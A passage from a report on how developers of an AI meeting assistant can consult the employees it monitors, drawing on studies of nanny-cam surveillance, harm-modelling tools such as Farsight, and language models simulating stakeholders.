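3. What the assistant does (20 minutes). The facilitator reads out a one-page description, then shows a summary and the performance notes on "Sam", an invented worker. One of the notes is wrong. "What surprises you? How might this mistake have happened? Who would notice it?"
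4. Threat modelling (25 minutes). Each person picks one thing they want to protect and goes through the five steps. "Who would you least like to have it? How could they get it? What would happen to you then? What do you do about it now?" They can answer for Sam if they would rather not talk about themselves.
5. The developer's list (10 minutes). "Here are the problems we had already thought of. Which have you seen happen? Which could happen where you work? Which of all the problems we've discussed matters most? Are there jobs this assistant shouldn't do at all?"
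6. Close (10 minutes). The facilitator reads the notes back, removes anything people want removed, and gives them a private way to add something later.

The second step includes a question about other worries because of the domestic workers. An employee may say she is far more afraid of redundancy than of the assistant, and the developer should then ask whether the performance notes could be used to help decide who is made redundant.

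The organisers of the online safety workshops displayed answers on a screen, which lets people respond to each other but also means one fluent answer can influence the rest. This is why everyone in the second step types an answer first. A client can do a shorter version alone, using a sample summary of a sales call instead of Sam's notes.

### Signs that a session has failed

People may be quiet in a session because they are content, or because they have noticed that a colleague knows their manager. To help tell which, the facilitator can compare what people typed anonymously with what they said aloud. If they typed several complaints but voiced none, they probably did not feel safe talking, and the next round should use individual interviews. If they complained in neither, a few people who have left the company are worth recruiting, since they depend on it less.

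Some participants may repeat what their employer has told them, such as "it's only there to help us". Their wording can suggest this, particularly when several people use the same phrase from a staff email. But others may have their own reasons for a favourable answer, like the domestic worker who valued cameras as evidence against a violent employer. To tell the difference, a facilitator can ask for an example of a time the assistant helped, which people with their own reasons can usually give.

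A session can also produce only complaints about the interface, such as small buttons or slow summaries, and the questions may be the cause. Partnership on AI's *The Role of Stakeholder Engagement in AI* explains that user testing traditionally concentrates on a product's features and may miss its wider social effects. The facilitator can ask what each problem led to. If an employee says that the summary arrives too late, for example, the facilitator may learn that her manager had already acted on a mistake.

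### The charge that consultation is for show

Even a frank and careful session may serve mainly to make a company look good. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper in favour of participatory AI, describes a worry about "participation-washing", a term it takes from Sloane and colleagues (2020). The term covers work that is mislabelled as participation or done weakly, and work that uses participants' voices to reach a goal chosen in advance. For example, a developer could interview six employees, leave every feature unchanged and advertise that it had "designed the assistant with workers".

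Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces part of the problem to participatory design itself, which began as a way to give workers power but has since moved towards improving products. People now get fewer chances to question whether a system should exist, and taking part can feel extractive. Young recommends starting with the people most likely to be harmed. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* acknowledges that many people, especially in communities that have been exploited, are already wary of projects led by companies.

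Słupska warns that "participatory" can become a gloss for ethics-washing, and applies the warning to her own academic research. Domestic workers had no part in the original funding application. The grant made her accountable to a funding body, and her academic career required her to publish, but she had no clear formal way of being accountable to the workers.

Partnership on AI's *Making AI Inclusive* says that staff who deal with the public need authority to act on what they hear, because otherwise people will probably see the consultation as "participant washing". Its 2025 guidance adds questions about power, including whether participants can veto the product, whether they can correct the company's account of what they said, and whether anyone will tell them what happened to their suggestions. Partnership on AI concedes that affected communities would ideally be able to reject harmful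 technology but currently can't.

This advice is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Much of the guidance consists of questions, so a company can answer "no" to the one about vetoes and proceed. The guidance also lists good publicity as a reason to consult people, and calls it "an easy win". That may help a junior researcher get a budget approved, but it is close to what the critics object to.

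A developer can make the charge easier to check by making commitments before the first interview. The invitation could name the person who will decide what to change and list the features that are open to change. Afterwards, the developer could send every participant the list of hazards they raised, with its decision and reason for each. Its customers should not claim that the session fulfils any legal duty they have to consult their own staff. If the developer has already promised the performance notes to a large customer and will not alter them, it should say so in the invitation, so that employees can decide whether to risk answering honestly.

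## What monitored people report that those in control do not

A developer of meeting software can talk to managers more easily than to the employees they monitor, because the managers are its customers. If managers already know what worries their staff, interviewing the staff puts those employees at some risk for little gain. Researchers can check whether managers know this by asking both groups about the same technology and comparing their answers. The fullest such comparison is about smart cameras in homes where nannies work, so it is only a partial guide to assistants that write appraisals.

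### Who might misuse the recordings

In 2019, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies, all in the United States. Twenty-two of the nannies had worked in a home with an indoor camera, and 15 of the parents had one. The researchers made sure no parent in the study employed any of the nannies, so that everyone could speak freely. This also means nobody can check a nanny's account against her own employer's.

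Parents who worried about their cameras mostly thought of outsiders, such as hackers or the manufacturer. Most did not see their own access to the footage as a privacy issue for the nanny, and many said they had not considered her privacy when deciding to use cameras. Some nannies worried about manufacturers, but most worried far more about the parents, who decided whether they kept their jobs. One was happy for a security company to control the footage, because then the parents couldn't use it to micromanage her.

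Parents who did not use their cameras to watch the nanny were especially unlikely to see the possibility of being watched as a threat to her, because they knew they weren't watching. But nannies rarely knew how often anyone looked, and an employer's habits can change. One nanny came back from leave to find a new camera and wondered whether the parents were checking on her more because she had taken time off. Similarly, a manager who has never opened an employee's recordings might honestly tell a developer that they are harmless, while the employee has no way of knowing whether the manager has opened them.

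Nannies also described how employers had used cameras. One left a family because the parents constantly checked the cameras and texted her about things they thought she was doing wrong. Another said her employers had fired her for using her phone for about ten minutes while the child played on the floor. She believed the real reason was her religion and the footage was an excuse.

Her story is more useful to a developer than a general complaint about privacy because it describes how monitoring can cause harm. An employer who wants to dismiss someone for a reason he can't admit looks through the recordings until he finds a small lapse. The camera works perfectly, so making it more accurate would not help. A meeting assistant could make this kind of search easier, since a manager can search a year of transcripts much faster than a parent can watch a week of video.

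Being watched also affected how some nannies behaved with the children. They found it harder to be silly or play normally on camera, and a few compared it to being on stage. Abu-Salma and colleagues cite similar findings from Hong Kong, where Filipina nannies told Johnson and colleagues that they did not give their best care while an employer watched. Several parents thought that cameras might improve a nanny's work, and most of them did not seem to consider that self-consciousness could make it worse. Most parents would not have listed this risk, even though it affects their children's care.

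When the interviewers asked about location-tracking apps, the nannies also worried that an employer might forget to switch the app off at the end of the working day. One had asked her employers for a separate tracking device so that she would not need an app on her own phone. None of the parents the researchers asked had tracked a nanny this way, and a couple called it too intrusive. The nannies were therefore mostly discussing something they had not experienced, but the hazard is specific and easy to remedy.

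### Different descriptions of the same behaviour

Some parents distinguished sharply between using a camera to check on their child and using it to monitor the nanny. Most nannies did not, because anyone checking on the child also sees what the nanny is doing. Nannies accepted the distinction more readily when parents were open about simply missing their children at work.

One parent said that if she saw the nanny serving whole grapes, she could use the camera's speaker to remind her to cut them up. Parents usually called this sort of message a reminder or a correction. Nannies tended to call it nitpicking if it happened often, and some feared the parents were looking for an excuse to fire them.

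A manager who reads every summary to check on a project might sincerely answer "no" when a developer asks, "Do you use the assistant to monitor your staff?" Better questions are how often managers open the recordings and what they did the last time they saw a problem. Employees can answer the same questions about what happens to them, so the developer can compare the two accounts without everyone having to agree on what "monitor" means.

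### What silence meant

Some parents assumed that a nanny who did not ask about cameras did not mind them. One parent installed a second camera without telling the nanny, because the nanny had seemed fine with the first. But several nannies said they kept quiet because a question might make them look as if they had something to hide. They wanted to know whether the cameras were there to check on them and how often anyone looked, even if they would not have objected to the answer.

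Most parents said they would not find such questions suspicious, but few had considered that a nanny might worry about seeming suspicious. Abu-Salma and colleagues treat the gap largely as a communication problem, and recommend ways to encourage employers to tell nannies about cameras and discuss them.

The nannies had some reason to be wary of asking about filming. Most of the parents said they would be less inclined to hire a nanny who objected to being filmed, and some wondered what she would be trying to get away with. A nanny can't easily predict whether a parent will take her question as an objection. Parents could reduce this risk by raising the subject first, which is what most of the nannies wanted.

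No parent knew of a nanny who had turned down or left a job because of cameras, but a few nannies had turned down jobs over undisclosed cameras and some had quit over how employers used them. Both accounts can be true because they concern different families. Nannies who leave may also tend to give their employers a safer reason. Similarly, a company that says "none of our staff has complained about the assistant" may be right and still know very little about what its staff think.

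Interviews in Jordan had a similar result, so the American finding is less likely to be peculiar to one sample. According to Abu-Salma and colleagues, Albayaydh and Flechais found that some employers there did not mention their devices because they assumed domestic workers would notice them. Workers might take this silence as a sign of distrust.

### How much the interviews can support

The nannies' interviews mostly took 60 to 90 minutes, while the parents' took 30 to 45. The researchers also analysed the parents' answers using themes developed from the nannies' interviews. This method is better at showing that parents did not mention something nannies cared about than at finding concerns that only parents had, so the study can't show that nannies see more hazards overall.

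The shorter interviews probably do not explain the main difference, because the interviewers asked parents directly about the nanny's privacy and most still had no concerns about it. But the researchers deliberately did not count how many people held each view and instead used words such as "most" and "some", so a developer can't use these interviews to estimate what share of employers would miss a particular hazard.

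Several papers draw on the same project, so they count as one study and do not independently confirm each other. *Bystanders’ Privacy* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik, 2020) reported preliminary findings from interviews with 26 nannies and 16 parents. The team later dropped one nanny's interview because a language barrier made it hard to interpret.

### Where the two sides agreed

Nannies and parents both generally regarded cameras as normal in homes where nannies work, and neither group expected nannies to decide whether a family had them. Both thought cameras in bathrooms were unacceptable. They gave similar reasons for having cameras, and both pointed out that footage could protect a nanny from a false accusation.

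Parents and nannies also agreed about most protections. Most people in both groups thought employers should tell nannies about indoor cameras, and neither group thought nannies should be able to delete footage. Some people in both groups liked the idea of a light that shows when someone is viewing the live video. A developer who asked only parents what safeguards to build could therefore have learned much of what the nannies wanted.

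The nannies did add some details. A few suggested limiting how long a camera keeps footage, which would protect nannies without letting them remove evidence. They were also more likely than the parents to want a law requiring employers to disclose cameras and get consent. The parents' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour, since some who believed in disclosure had not told their own nannies about the cameras.

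Asking monitored people can reveal benefits that the buyer would happily provide. Some nannies, for example, wanted to use the camera in a child's bedroom as a baby monitor. Most parents who hadn't offered this had no objection but hadn't thought it would be useful. A similarly easy improvement to the meeting assistant might be to let employees search the transcripts of meetings they attended.

The two groups' views were much closer on smart speakers and televisions, which parents had not bought to watch anyone. But some nannies were unconcerned because they did not know what a device could do. One had never considered that a smart speaker could record her, and said its presence wouldn't bother her unless she knew that it recorded her. Several parents did not know that their speakers kept a history of requests.

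An owner can use a smart speaker to listen to someone remotely, but as far as the participants knew, this had not happened to any of them. One nanny came close to identifying the risk when she said that parents need not mention a speaker unless it let them listen to her conversations. A developer who interviewed both sides without explaining the device might easily be reassured by their agreement, even though neither side had the information it needed.

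### Watching a plaza and being watched on it

Nannies and parents differ in many ways besides who controls the camera, so interviews with them can't isolate the effect of a person's role. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) came closer in *The Watcher and the Watched*. They put a camera on a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a large screen covering the window of an office below. They then surveyed 750 people on the plaza and interviewed another 120 people.

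Thirty interviewees were on the plaza, where the camera could film them, and 30 were in the office with the screen. Each group had 15 men and 15 women. The interviewers asked whether it would be all right to show the picture in seven places, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world. They also asked about recording the picture and whether the existing display violated privacy.

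| Answer | Men watching | Men watched | Women watching | Women watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to show the picture (average for the seven places) | 2% | 26% | 42% | 45% |
| Not all right to record it | 53% | 60% | 79% | 93% |
| The display violates privacy | 23% | 21% | 36% | 21% |

On the seven places, men objected far more when they were on the plaza than when viewing it from the office. If role made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in 70 studies. Women objected about equally in both roles. A company that tested such a screen only on male office workers would have heard almost no objections, while female office workers would have told it much of what people on the plaza thought.

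When asked directly about privacy, the people being watched were no more critical than the watchers. Women on the plaza were less likely than women in the office to call the display a violation. The wording may have affected this, because the interviewers asked people on the plaza about "your privacy" and people in the office about "people's privacy", and some people may worry more about strangers' privacy than their own.

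All these figures come from very small groups, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about seven points. The gap between the women's answers on privacy violation amounts to roughly two people. The women's answers about the seven places were nearly equal, but a larger sample could still show a moderate difference. Ninety percent of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25, so they may not represent older office workers.

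Another 60 people, half of them men, sat in the same office without the screen and imagined it. Half the group could see the plaza through the real window, and the others faced a closed curtain. The men who imagined the screen objected to about 32% of the seven uses on average, much like the men on the plaza. This suggests that having the screen made men less critical, rather than being watched making them more critical. Unfamiliarity with the view is unlikely to explain why men who imagined the screen objected more than men who had it, because those at the real window saw almost exactly what the screen would have shown and objected nearly as much as those facing the curtain.

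If the same thing happens with meeting software, managers may be more critical before they start using the performance notes than afterwards, so a developer would do well to interview some of them before their company installs the assistant. The plaza study can't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it applies to someone whose job is to supervise the people on the screen.

Also, the study measured whether people thought the display was all right, not whether they could identify hazards. A man who thinks it is all right might still be able to explain how a stalker could use it, and a woman who thinks it is wrong might not have any particular harm in mind. Friedman and colleagues did ask people for their reasons, which included physical danger, embarrassment and the lack of consent, but the groups were too small to compare statistically who gave which reasons.

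One pattern in the larger survey could still help to rank hazards. Most people gave the same answer for all seven places where the picture might be shown. Of the 294 whose answers varied, 80% objected to showing it in a single flat half a mile away, while 66% objected to showing it in thousands of local homes. One interviewee said viewers in Tokyo bothered her less because they could not come to the plaza.

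A developer who ranked risks by the number of viewers would rank them wrongly for these people. An employee might similarly mind one colleague reading a meeting assistant's transcript more than a supplier storing thousands of transcripts.

### The same people as owners and visitors

People who control smart devices at home can be monitored by devices in other people's homes. Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *My Best Friend’s Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, surveyed 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, Britain and the United States, and asked each of them about both settings. Asking the same people about both avoids comparing two groups that might differ in age, income or attitude to technology.

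The survey also came closer to measuring which hazards people identify, because it asked them to describe their concerns in their own words before it mentioned privacy. About 51% named a concern about devices in their own homes, but only 33% named one about devices in other people's homes, where they have less control.

Part of the difference may come from the survey itself. The question about people's own homes always came first, so some may have felt they had already answered when they reached the one about other people's homes. People also use their own devices more often and have more chances to notice faults. Only 10% knew any of the privacy settings on the device the survey asked about in someone else's home, compared with 63% in their own.

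The concerns also differed in kind, although data collection and storage came top in both settings, especially the worry that devices were listening to conversations. Video was the third most common concern in other people's homes but was not a common concern in people's own homes. Some people were relaxed about their own cameras because they knew who could see the footage, whereas a visitor might worry about a hidden camera. People were more concerned about data misuse and network connections in their own homes.

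Visitors worry about different things than the people who control the devices, so a developer who only counted concerns would wrongly conclude that visitors add little. The visitors' concerns were also mostly ordinary ones about other people's homes. Someone whose employer owns the camera has more at stake than a visitor, who can often leave.

Other studies found less difference between owners and visitors. *Owning and Sharing* (Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea, 2021) found that household users and visitors had similar concerns about smart speakers, including constant monitoring and not knowing how the speaker worked. *You just can’t know about everything* (Marky, Prange and colleagues, 2020) found that visitors had similar privacy preferences to device owners, but lacked the means to judge the possible consequences of data collection.

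The results are easier to reconcile if people's views diverge most when the owner can use the device against the other person. Nannies and parents also had similar views on speakers, and differed most over indoor cameras that parents could use to supervise the nannies. If so, employees and managers would have similar worries about an assistant that only takes minutes, such as leaks and mistakes, but would differ more once it started drafting appraisals. This is a guess from studies of homes, but a developer could test it by interviewing people at one company that uses the performance notes and another that does not.

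It also matters which bystanders the researchers ask. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) examined tensions between device owners and the people who come across their devices. According to Abu-Salma and colleagues' summary, people had quite different concerns as owners and as bystanders, but felt more positive about devices in other people's homes while working than in other situations. The kind of work was unclear. A nanny who spends her whole working day near a camera might have more to fear from it than a plumber who is there for an hour.

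Visitors can also misunderstand what a device does. Marky, Prange and colleagues (2021), in *Roles Matter!*, asked 15 people to imagine living in a smart home and 15 to imagine visiting one, and had them draw where the data goes. Six visitors believed that, apart from cameras and motion sensors, devices collected data about them only when they used the devices. Nine residents included companies or service providers in their drawings, compared with two visitors.

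On the other hand, three visitors drew a guest, while no residents did. Each group tended to leave out something the other included, so a developer would learn more by consulting both. The numbers are small, and only six of the 15 "residents" owned smart devices. The rest were interested in buying some, so the comparison partly measures which role people were imagining.

### AI cameras, old profiles and agencies

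Most of these studies concern devices that capture or transmit information. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* reports some more specific worries that arise because AI can also interpret that information. Researchers interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about cameras and smart speakers. All of them regularly used or encountered AI-driven devices both at work and in their own homes.

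Some cameras could detect a baby crying and send an alert. Workers feared that an employer might use these alerts to measure how quickly they responded, even though they couldn't control when the alerts came. Even an accurate alert could be unfair evidence against a nanny, who might be helping another child or have decided to let the baby settle. A meeting assistant that counts how often someone speaks could be similarly unfair to an employee who says little because she is taking careful notes.

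A worker known as P15 found a previous employee's name still stored in an employer's smart speaker and wondered what would happen to her own data after she left. Others also wanted employers to delete their records at the end of a job. A developer can investigate this hazard directly by checking what remains when a customer removes someone's account.

Employers might easily overlook a former worker's profile, since it causes them no trouble. The American parents who did not know their speakers kept a history would probably not have thought to delete it. But the British researchers interviewed no employers, so they could not establish whether employers knew about these old profiles or had already considered the problem.

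Some employers also asked workers to review what children said to smart speakers. P15 thought this intruded on her privacy and the child's. Workers feared that employers would blame them if something went wrong. A developer might add a history of children's questions as a safety feature without realising that it gives the nanny an extra job with no agreed rules.

The workers also criticised the agencies that placed them. Some said agencies listened mainly to employers, gave no training on privacy and used vague contracts in which "CCTV" could include a camera that analyses sound. For workers from abroad, an agency could also control access to future jobs and affect their visas. Several felt unable to refuse a home with intrusive cameras because they might lose their job or future placements.

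The researchers therefore describe agencies as "institutional adversaries" in their threat model. The label fits an agency that punishes a worker for refusing surveillance. But most of the examples show agencies making it harder for workers to avoid harm from an employer, and give little evidence that agencies themselves watch workers or misuse footage. In a risk assessment, the agencies' role would mainly affect the chance that a worker can avoid or limit the harm, though it would still matter a great deal for any safeguard that relies on workers objecting.

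The interviewers asked about agencies, so the topic did not necessarily come from the workers. The American interviews could hardly have tested the same idea, because most of those nannies had not worked with an agency and none of the parents had hired through one. Finding this source of threat may depend on recruiting people whom agencies place and asking them about agencies.

The researchers also say that data crosses between households, but most of their examples are of habits carried from one household to another. P13, for instance, learned how employers could store recordings, then put stickers on the front door to tell passers-by about a smart doorbell and limited its facial recognition. Others disabled cloud backups at home. This evidence is not enough for a developer to add "recordings move from the employer's home to the worker's" to a list of hazards.

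The examples suggest that people who have been monitored may become more considerate owners. P15 said she would not watch visitors in a way she disliked being watched at work. Interviewees may exaggerate their good behaviour, and the researchers did not inspect anyone's devices. Still, a developer choosing managers to consult might learn more from those who have had a manager read notes about them.

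### Managers and workers

People who control monitoring at work can recognise some of its harms. Abu-Salma and colleagues cite a survey by Berridge and colleagues in which many administrators of care facilities thought that cameras in residents' rooms would deter abuse. But a sizeable minority expected the cameras to lower morale and reduce trust between administrators and staff. In separate interviews by Sugihara and colleagues, caregivers worried that they would not feel free to take proper breaks. An administrator could predict lower morale without realising that a camera covers the only place where staff can rest.

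*From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports a similar difference over AI that coordinates people's work. Managers valued it for productivity and oversight, and understood how one worker's departure from the plan could disrupt everyone else's work. Workers often judged its instructions mainly by how they affected their own immediate tasks. Each group knew things the other didn't, so a developer who listened only to workers might underestimate the harm of ignoring an instruction.

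Workers also said that other people tended to presume the AI was right. They wanted to challenge patterns in what it produced as well as individual results. With the meeting assistant, for example, an employee might correct a task it assigned to the wrong person. It would be harder to challenge notes that repeatedly call her "hesitant" because she waits for colleagues to finish speaking. Each note might seem reasonable to a manager who reads only that one.

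The presumption that the AI is right also affects the earlier estimate that somebody catches nine errors in ten. If managers trust the assistant more than the employee, she may notice a mistake and still be unable to get it corrected. A button for reporting errors would not solve this unless somebody took the reports seriously.

One worker missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced. Before the system, people could ask a human manager questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace operated. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) found a related concern when managers and workers discussed "manager clone agents", AI systems that would stand in for a manager. Managers might want to give these agents repetitive tasks that workers see as important for building relationships and trust.

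Both sides also said workers would resist such agents unless the agents brought them concrete benefits. One participant thought workers might feel they had two bosses, one of them a detached version of their manager that kept asking questions. The discussion was speculative, so it is better evidence of what people can anticipate than of what happens after a company installs such a system.

### How these findings could change a list

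None of these findings comes from comparing a developer's list of risks before and after a consultation, so the last column below is a judgment about how each finding could change a list written with only the people in control in mind.

| Finding | Source | What those in control said | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own access threatens the nanny | Abu-Salma and colleagues | Most parents did not see it that way | New source of threat |
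| An employer can use a small lapse on camera as an excuse to fire someone | Abu-Salma and colleagues | No parent mentioned firing a nanny over footage | New route to a known harm |
| Self-consciousness can make childcare worse | Abu-Salma and colleagues | Most parents had not considered it | New hazard |
| A tracking app may keep running after work | Abu-Salma and colleagues | A couple of parents called tracking too intrusive | New hazard |
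| Nannies may stay silent despite having concerns | Abu-Salma and colleagues | Some parents took silence for indifference | Higher ranking for hazards that produce few complaints |
| Men objected more on the plaza than at the screen | Friedman and colleagues | Men at the screen rarely objected; women often did | Ranking at most |
| Video is a more prominent worry in other people's homes | Despres and colleagues | The same people worried less about video at home | Higher ranking |
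| A worker's profile may outlast the job | *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* | No employers interviewed | New hazard |
| Crying alerts could become a measure of performance | *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* | No employers interviewed | New route to a known harm |
| Agencies can make it harder to refuse monitoring | *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* | No employers or agencies interviewed | New source of threat, or higher ranking |
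| Workers need to challenge patterns in AI output | *From Tool to Agent* | Managers stressed the disruption when workers don't comply | New route to a known harm |
| Handing routine contact to AI may weaken trust | *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* | Managers may see the same tasks as repetitive work | New hazard |

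## Whether developers can find the same risks without asking

A developer could reasonably skip interviewing the people a meeting assistant monitors if a checklist, a language model or a team of expert testers would find the same hazards. Studies since 2024 have found that some of these substitutes help developers list more harms. But none compared those lists with what monitored people reported about the same system, so the evidence on whether substitutes can replace consultation is indirect.

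### Checklists and taxonomies of harm

A harm taxonomy sorts the ways technology can hurt people into categories. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) and *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) both use a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which has 20 categories in five groups. These categories cover most of the harms the meeting assistant could do to an employee. For example, a lost bonus is an economic loss, the time she spends checking summaries is increased labour, and a manager reading her private remarks is a privacy violation.

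A taxonomy names harms, but the developer also needs to know the hazards that lead to them. An engineer couldn't tell from the words "economic loss" that the assistant credits tasks to the wrong person. Checklists of questions are more likely to help developers find hazards. Microsoft's guide to harm modelling, for example, includes questions about stakeholders who are not customers, such as what they value and how the technology could hurt them. A developer who answered these for the client might well think of what happens after the client hangs up, but the answers depend on how much the developer knows about clients.

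Privacy specialists use a similar tool, the privacy impact assessment, which is a structured report on how a product's design could harm people's privacy. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, point out that its guidance is often too generic and that preparing one takes expertise most product teams lack. They built a simpler worksheet and a version with suggestions from a language model, and tested them with 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts. Thirteen privacy experts judged the results high quality with either version, but found the risks more relevant and more clearly described when the practitioners had the model's help.

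A practitioner who tried an early prototype of Privy did not like to assume that users would do "something pretty bad". This reluctance could matter more with a meeting assistant, where the user is a manager whose company is paying for the product. Even if a worksheet includes a box for misuse, the developer may leave it nearly empty.

What a list contains also depends on who wrote it. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) cites Rao and colleagues' analysis of the documentation published with AI models. Developers tended to report technical problems such as bias, while researchers reported effects on society and threats to human agency. A taxonomy written by researchers can therefore add to a developer's list. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted reported failures from the viewpoint of the organisation deploying the AI, and damage to that organisation's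 reputation ranked first. A list compiled this way for the meeting assistant would put the employer's reputation first and might leave out damage to the employee's reputation.

Lay people can add still more risks. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 Americans to think of uses for AI and imagine how each could cause harm. Some of the harms they named complement the experts' taxonomies, such as distrust in institutions. This is some evidence that expert lists are incomplete, though the participants were imagining AI in general and the harms they added were broad.

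### Software that prompts developers to imagine harm

Farsight, built at Google Research, was an early attempt to get developers to think about affected people while they work. It is meant for people who write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. When someone writes a prompt, Farsight shows news reports about related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to generate possible uses of the application, people each use might affect, and ways it might harm them. In the full version, users explore these in a branching diagram, where they can add, edit and delete entries. Farsight Lite has only an alert and a sidebar, with one directly affected person for each use.

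Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 Google employees who wrote prompts, most of them software engineers or product managers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. Next, they listed harms from a program that detects toxic text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document that combined Microsoft's questions with the Shelby taxonomy. Fourteen people used each aid. Everyone then listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Twenty-eight of them also did a fourth task, about a maths tutor, using a different aid. Participants were split into six conditions of seven people, which differed in the order of the aids and whether they included the fourth task.

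After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms unaided than they had at the start. Those who used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who used the document listed 0.14 fewer. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the increases, because the people who used the document had just as much practice. But participants took the last test immediately after using the aid, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until their next project.

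The sessions produced 989 harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four who wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe each harm was without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average ratings did not change. This is only weak evidence that the extra harms were as good as the earlier ones, because the raters often disagreed.

The aids also changed how participants looked for harms. At first, most worked from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using the aids, more of them began with who might use the feature and for what. The full version of Farsight did the most to make them consider people indirectly affected, including people mentioned in a text who never use the tool, but Farsight Lite produced a slightly larger increase in the number of harms listed. Developers therefore can't tell from the length of the list whether an aid helps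 them consider monitored people.

One of Farsight's suggestions resembles the problem of the performance notes. The model sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use the program that detects toxic text to screen job applicants. Most participants had not expected this use, and it led some to imagine the department searching applicants' social media. Software can evidently suggest that a customer might use a harmless tool against its own staff, without any of them having to say so.

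Developers can still reject the harms a model suggests. When the model generated harms to people who didn't use an application, such as students falling behind without the maths tutor, some participants thought them crucial and others argued that they shouldn't count. In the paper's worked example, an imaginary teacher building a writing tutor deletes the entry about teachers losing their jobs.

No affected people imagined or rated harms in the study. Wang and colleagues say that people from the communities at risk would ideally have done some of the rating, but that the team lacked the time and resources to recruit them. The experiment therefore shows that software can help Google employees imagine more harms, but can't show whether these match the harms affected people would report. A similar tool would presumably make better suggestions today, because language models have improved greatly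 since 2024, but that question would remain unanswered.

Later work suggests that such help works better for some subjects than others. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom had an AI tool to consult. Teams discussing a companion chatbot listed 48% more impacts with the tool, counting benefits, risks and remedies together. The number of risks alone rose 20%, from 80 to 96. For software that allocates donated kidneys, the number of risks rose only from 42 to 46, and their quality barely improved.

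Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks it suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people suggested were more often about long-term effects and whole systems. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. A team of engineers probably knows plenty about bad meeting summaries and much less about how an agency decides which workers to place again.

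### Language models playing stakeholders

A developer can also have a language model play the employee or the client and generate that person's worries. ECHO sometimes comes close to this but relies mainly on human judgment. GPT-4 drafted a list of the people involved in two uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring staff, and the researchers kept four roles for each. The model then helped write 40 short scenarios in which a biased system affected someone in one of these roles. The hiring roles were the applicant, disadvantaged groups of applicants, the developer and the company.

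After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 university students each judged two scenarios, choosing up to two harms for each from a fixed list based on the Shelby taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. The harms chosen varied with the role in question. When the system had been tested on unrepresentative data, 72% of the answers about applicants included lost opportunities. When the hiring system ran without supervision, 56% of the answers about its developers included a loss of control.

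Tantalaki and colleagues pooled the students' answers with the model's and did not compare the two. Each scenario had about 16 answers on average, only one of them from the model, so the results mostly reflect the students' opinions. Many of the students had presumably been patients or applied for a job, but few could have answered from experience on behalf of a hospital.

ECHO's design also limits which harms it can reveal. Nobody could add a harm that was missing from the list. Every scenario starts from a bias in the system, so a hazard that arises when the system works perfectly is easy to miss. "Deployment bias", which covers using a system in a setting it wasn't built for, is the partial exception. A scenario about deployment bias could reveal the danger of using minutes to write appraisals, but one about biased data would not reveal that the assistant keeps recording after the client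 leaves.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, rely much more on simulation. They start with roles such as developer, end user and regulator. A model plays each role and names other people whom the system affects or who influence it. They repeat this with the new roles until no more appear or they reach a set limit. The simulated stakeholders then generate risks and pass them along a network, so each can build on the others' work. For the meeting assistant, the first stage alone might add the agency and the employee's partner to the developer's list of stakeholders.

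Zhou and colleagues checked the models' output against 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Of these, 108 (44%) matched at least one risk a model had generated. The practitioners all used companion chatbots themselves, so the models missed more than half of the risks a fairly well-informed group listed. Some of the missed risks may have been trivial, though, and the comparison was with practitioners rather than people the chatbots had harmed.

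Zhou and colleagues also report that their simulated network produced more novel risks than a single model did. But they scored only the risks that matched one of the practitioners', so the scores can't show that the network found anything the practitioners had missed. The entry that expert raters judged most novel came from a simulated parent and was about children relying too heavily on a chatbot, a danger that earlier research had already described.

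In a second test, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Six teams started with risks from the simulation and five with risks from the practitioners. All the teams then worked outwards from the chatbot by asking what would happen next. The teams that started with simulated risks listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones. The teams with simulated risks listed slightly fewer risks about privacy and security, an average of 1.0 compared with 1.5. Eleven teams are too few to support a firm conclusion about that gap, but it is a reason for caution about using the method on an assistant that records people.

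Zhou and colleagues say that developers should not use the simulation to avoid involving real people, or present its output to regulators as a substitute for real people's evidence. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) supports this caution. It found that when models answer surveys in place of people, their answers are too consistent, cover too narrow a range and differ between demographic groups in ways that real people's answers do not. For example, ten simulated domestic workers might all dislike cameras even if real workers' opinions varied.

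*SimBench* (2025) tested how well models simulate human behaviour. It found that leading models had limited ability and warned against relying on them where mistakes could hurt people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models could reproduce some stages of people's thinking about healthcare decisions, but departed from it on the decisions with serious consequences. If the same is true at work, a model might reproduce an employee's complaints about being recorded but be wrong about whether she would raise them with her manager.

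### Expert testers

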